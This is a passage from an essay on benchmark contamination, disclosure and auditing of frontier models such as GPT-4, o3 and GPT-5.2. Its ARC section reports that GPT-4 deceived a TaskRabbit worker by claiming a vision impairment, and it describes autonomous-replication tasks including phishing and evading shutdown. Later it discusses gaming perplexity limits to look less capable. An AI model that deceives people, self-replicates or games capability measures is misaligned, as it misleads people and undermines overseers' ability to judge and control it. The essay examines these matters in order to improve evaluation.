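The inflation was probably small. Take a group of 25 problems in which six had leaked, and suppose that GPT-4 would have had a pass rate of 30% on every problem without the leak. OpenAI's published scores are compatible with a benefit of up to about 20 points on flagged problems, so let recall raise the pass rate on those six to 50%. The average logarithm then rises by

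(6/25) × ln(0.50/0.30) ≈ 0.12

and the typical pass rate that the curve describes goes from 30% to about 34%. Few safety decisions would turn on four points.

A sudden improvement in recall at GPT-4's size would have been more serious, since larger models memorize more and the smaller models would not have shown it. But GPT-4 should then have beaten the forecast, and OpenAI reported no group in which it clearly did. If recall had grown steadily with size, its effect would have been included in the curve, and neither OpenAI's chart nor its description could reveal it.

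OpenAI avoided this problem in a companion forecast. It predicted GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on code from its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. That forecast was also accurate, and it used models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. But nobody can tell from a loss figure which tasks a model can do, so OpenAI also used HumanEval.

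The more important limitation is that HumanEval consists of short programming exercises, and accurately forecasting a model's score on them is weak evidence about whether it can deceive people or break into computers. OpenAI conceded that some capabilities remain hard to predict. It gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task on which earlier models had got worse as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

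Outsiders also couldn't verify the forecast. OpenAI wrote that it had registered the predictions before training ended, but it didn't release the small models, and its charts show computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

### The Alignment Research Center's test

The best-known outside test of GPT-4's dangers came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became a separate organization, METR. OpenAI described the test in the system card, a document on GPT-4's risks that it published with the technical report. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could keep itself running and spread without human help.

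ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. It broke this down into tasks such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open language model on a new server, and hiring people through the website TaskRabbit. In the episode that got the most press, a TaskRabbit worker asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot, and it replied that it had a vision impairment.

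ARC concluded from these preliminary experiments that the versions it had tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

ARC could prompt several early versions of GPT-4 and observe what they did, but it couldn't fine-tune them (train them further on the tasks) and didn't have the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements relevant to the earlier versions' limitations, including the ability to work with longer texts. It also wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

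Undisclosed training data did little harm to ARC's test. If GPT-4's training data included descriptions of similar tasks, that could only have helped it, and it still failed. The danger was that ARC had underestimated the model. A model may fail because it lacks an ability or because the tester hasn't found the right way to bring it out, and fine-tuning is one of the better ways to tell which. Giving ARC the final model and more time would have helped much more than giving it access to the training data.

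ARC was part of a larger effort in which OpenAI hired over 50 experts in fields including cybersecurity and biological risks to try to make GPT-4 behave harmfully. OpenAI then used their findings to train the model to refuse more requests. Outsiders learned the results mostly from OpenAI's own summary.

### The arguments for and against disclosure

Critics immediately objected to the secrecy. BigDATAwire (2023) reported that Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI complained on Twitter that the 98-page GPT-4 paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. Schmidt told The Verge that people need to know what went into a model to make informed decisions about where it won't work, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. This is a safety concern because a user would want to know whether GPT-4's bar exam answers drew on practice material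 before relying on it for an unusual contract.

BigDATAwire also quoted Katharine Sanderson, who reported in Nature that researchers were excited about GPT-4 but frustrated by the secrecy around its engineering. One of them, Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, called closed models a dead end for science because other researchers can't build on them. She added that OpenAI's safety assurances weren't enough when nobody could see the data.

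Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, argued in her 2023 essay *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" for scientific purposes. Willison quotes the essay in a post of the same name. Rogers proposed that nobody should require researchers to compare their work with a model that isn't open and reasonably reproducible. Academic reviewers often demand a comparison with the best model available, which in 2023 was GPT-4. If GPT-4 had trained on the test, a researcher with an honest new method would lose to it unfairly and have no way to prove it.

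Rogers's rule is sensible, but the claim behind it is too strong. Outsiders learned a good deal about GPT-4 without access to its training data, including that exposure to old Codeforces problems explains much of its success on them. The rule also doesn't help in judging risk, because a scientist can leave a closed model out of a paper, but a regulator has to deal with the most capable model, which is usually closed.

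OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for secrecy. On safety, Sutskever told The Verge that publishing how to build AI makes no sense if it is going to become extremely powerful, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly in earlier years. Someone who accepts this argument could still want an independent review of the data. OpenAI seemed to agree, writing in the technical report that it was "committed to independent auditing of our technologies."

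The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, allows a rough comparison of OpenAI with its rivals. Its first edition, in October 2023, scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclosed. OpenAI got 48 points for GPT-4, the third-highest total, but only 2 of the 10 points for data. The average for data was also 2, and Anthropic and Amazon got none. So it was normal for the industry that OpenAI disclosed little about its data, and its rivals' benchmark scores were no easier to check. The 2025 edition, which used revised questions, found that the average total had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Training data was still among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

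### AlphaCode 2 and FrontierMath

Google DeepMind announced AlphaCode 2, a system for programming contests, in December 2023. Horace He, who had run the first Codeforces test on GPT-4, found the accounts AlphaCode 2 had used on the site and calculated its rating from their public submissions. The rating was roughly 1650, better than about 85% to 90% of users and consistent with Google DeepMind's announcement.

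It bothered him that AlphaCode 2 had solved a problem rated 3200, when the next hardest it solved was rated 2200 and it solved only a handful above 1600. One would expect this sort of outlier if a solution had leaked into the training data.

Rémi Leblond, who had worked on AlphaCode 2, answered that the model's training data had never included the problem, its solutions or its tutorial. He said he couldn't reveal much about the pre-training data, but that the team had searched it and found no match. He added that the model couldn't reproduce the problem. The data for the later training stage ended well before the contest. AlphaCode 2 also solved this problem several orders of magnitude less often, per attempt, than problems it had trained on.

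That last comparison is better evidence than anything OpenAI published about GPT-4, because it measures what exposure does to this particular model and then tests for the same effect. But only Google DeepMind could make the comparison. Horace He reasonably decided to take the results at face value, and he had little alternative. He could check the rating himself because Codeforces publishes submissions, but he had to take Leblond's word about leakage.

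FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, led to a similar dispute. Epoch AI, a research organization, had commissioned hundreds of very hard problems and kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models couldn't train on them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had solved around 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

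Epoch AI admitted in January 2025 that it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was preparing another set whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed o3's score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the result until it had run its own test.

The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model wasn't the one from December, OpenAI had probably let the earlier one compute for longer, and the set of problems had changed. These differences also meant that the new score couldn't confirm the original claim. Keeping a benchmark secret protects against accidental leaks from the web, but it offers little assurance when the developer has the answers.

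### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

By 2026, OpenAI was publishing evidence of contamination in its own models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, mostly bugs, that OpenAI selected with professional engineers in 2024. A model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The results matter for safety as well as marketing, because OpenAI tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs.

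In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

Some tests rejected correct solutions. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 didn't solve consistently and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84%, so the best published score at the time, 80.9%, was already close to that limit.

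Some of the answers were also in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. Its written reasoning for one of them included a setting that the tests required but the description didn't mention, along with the software version that introduced it. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, they added about six points to its score.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns to see what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the official fix and could have given the answer away, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints.

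OpenAI relied on the same kind of evidence that outsiders had used on GPT-4. It could have searched GPT-5.2's training data for the fixes, but it reported only what the models wrote. Others can repeat most of the questioning, so this evidence is easier to check than the 2023 tables. Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. If so, a model that scores 80.3% must get at least 10 of those percentage points from broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, which overstates the model's ability. Others require details that nobody could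 infer, so a model that passes them has either guessed well or seen the answer.

OpenAI warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, a developer's arguments that a model is safe to release. A developer that takes a low score as a real limit on a model's abilities could release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

### What an outsider can check now

Three newer kinds of disclosure might seem to help: published perplexity figures, the EU's training-data summaries, and the outside audits that six companies have promised the White House.

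Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that a model assigns to a text of N tokens,

loss = −(log p) / N

perplexity = e^loss

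A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits and not cross any of them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but pointed out that the measure doesn't capture anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on a combined measure of capability and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit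 on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also objected that perplexity is easy to game. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay under a limit.

The usual worry is that contamination inflates benchmark scores, which benefits a developer advertising them. A developer trying to stay under a capability limit would instead want its model to look less capable. An auditor would therefore have to watch for scores that are too high or too low, whether by accident or on purpose.

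Published perplexity figures can't reveal contamination in a benchmark, because each is a single average over text that the developer chose. It would be far more useful if outsiders could see the probability of each token in text they chose themselves. They could then test whether the model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's examples in their published order than in a shuffled order, which they couldn't do with GPT-4.

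The EU's AI Act requires companies that have released a general-purpose model in the EU since August 2025 to publish a summary of its training content. In the European Commission's template, companies give the approximate amount of each type of data, the names of large public datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by volume. They have until August 2027 to do the same for models released before August 2025.

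Such a summary could have shown whether OpenAI had collected pages from Codeforces, if the site was large enough to be listed. It wouldn't have shown which problems were on those pages, how often their solutions appeared elsewhere, or whether somebody had posted LSAT questions on a forum. It would have helped outsiders judge which benchmarks to suspect, but it wouldn't have let them confirm the suspicion.

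Auditors could in principle go much further. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is a deadline for hiring the auditors but none for them to finish. The companies also promised internal safety teams, a roadmap for technical controls, minimum standards for those controls by the end of January, and a board committee to review compliance. None of these commitments mentions training data. An auditor could check that a company follows its own procedures without examining the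 training data.

In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary whose full headline refers to a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair when each company chooses its own auditor.

Of the three, only the audits could let someone outside the company check for contamination, and only if the contracts allow it. The auditor would need to search the pre-training and post-training data for test questions it chose, by meaning as well as exact wording, and be free to publish how many it found.
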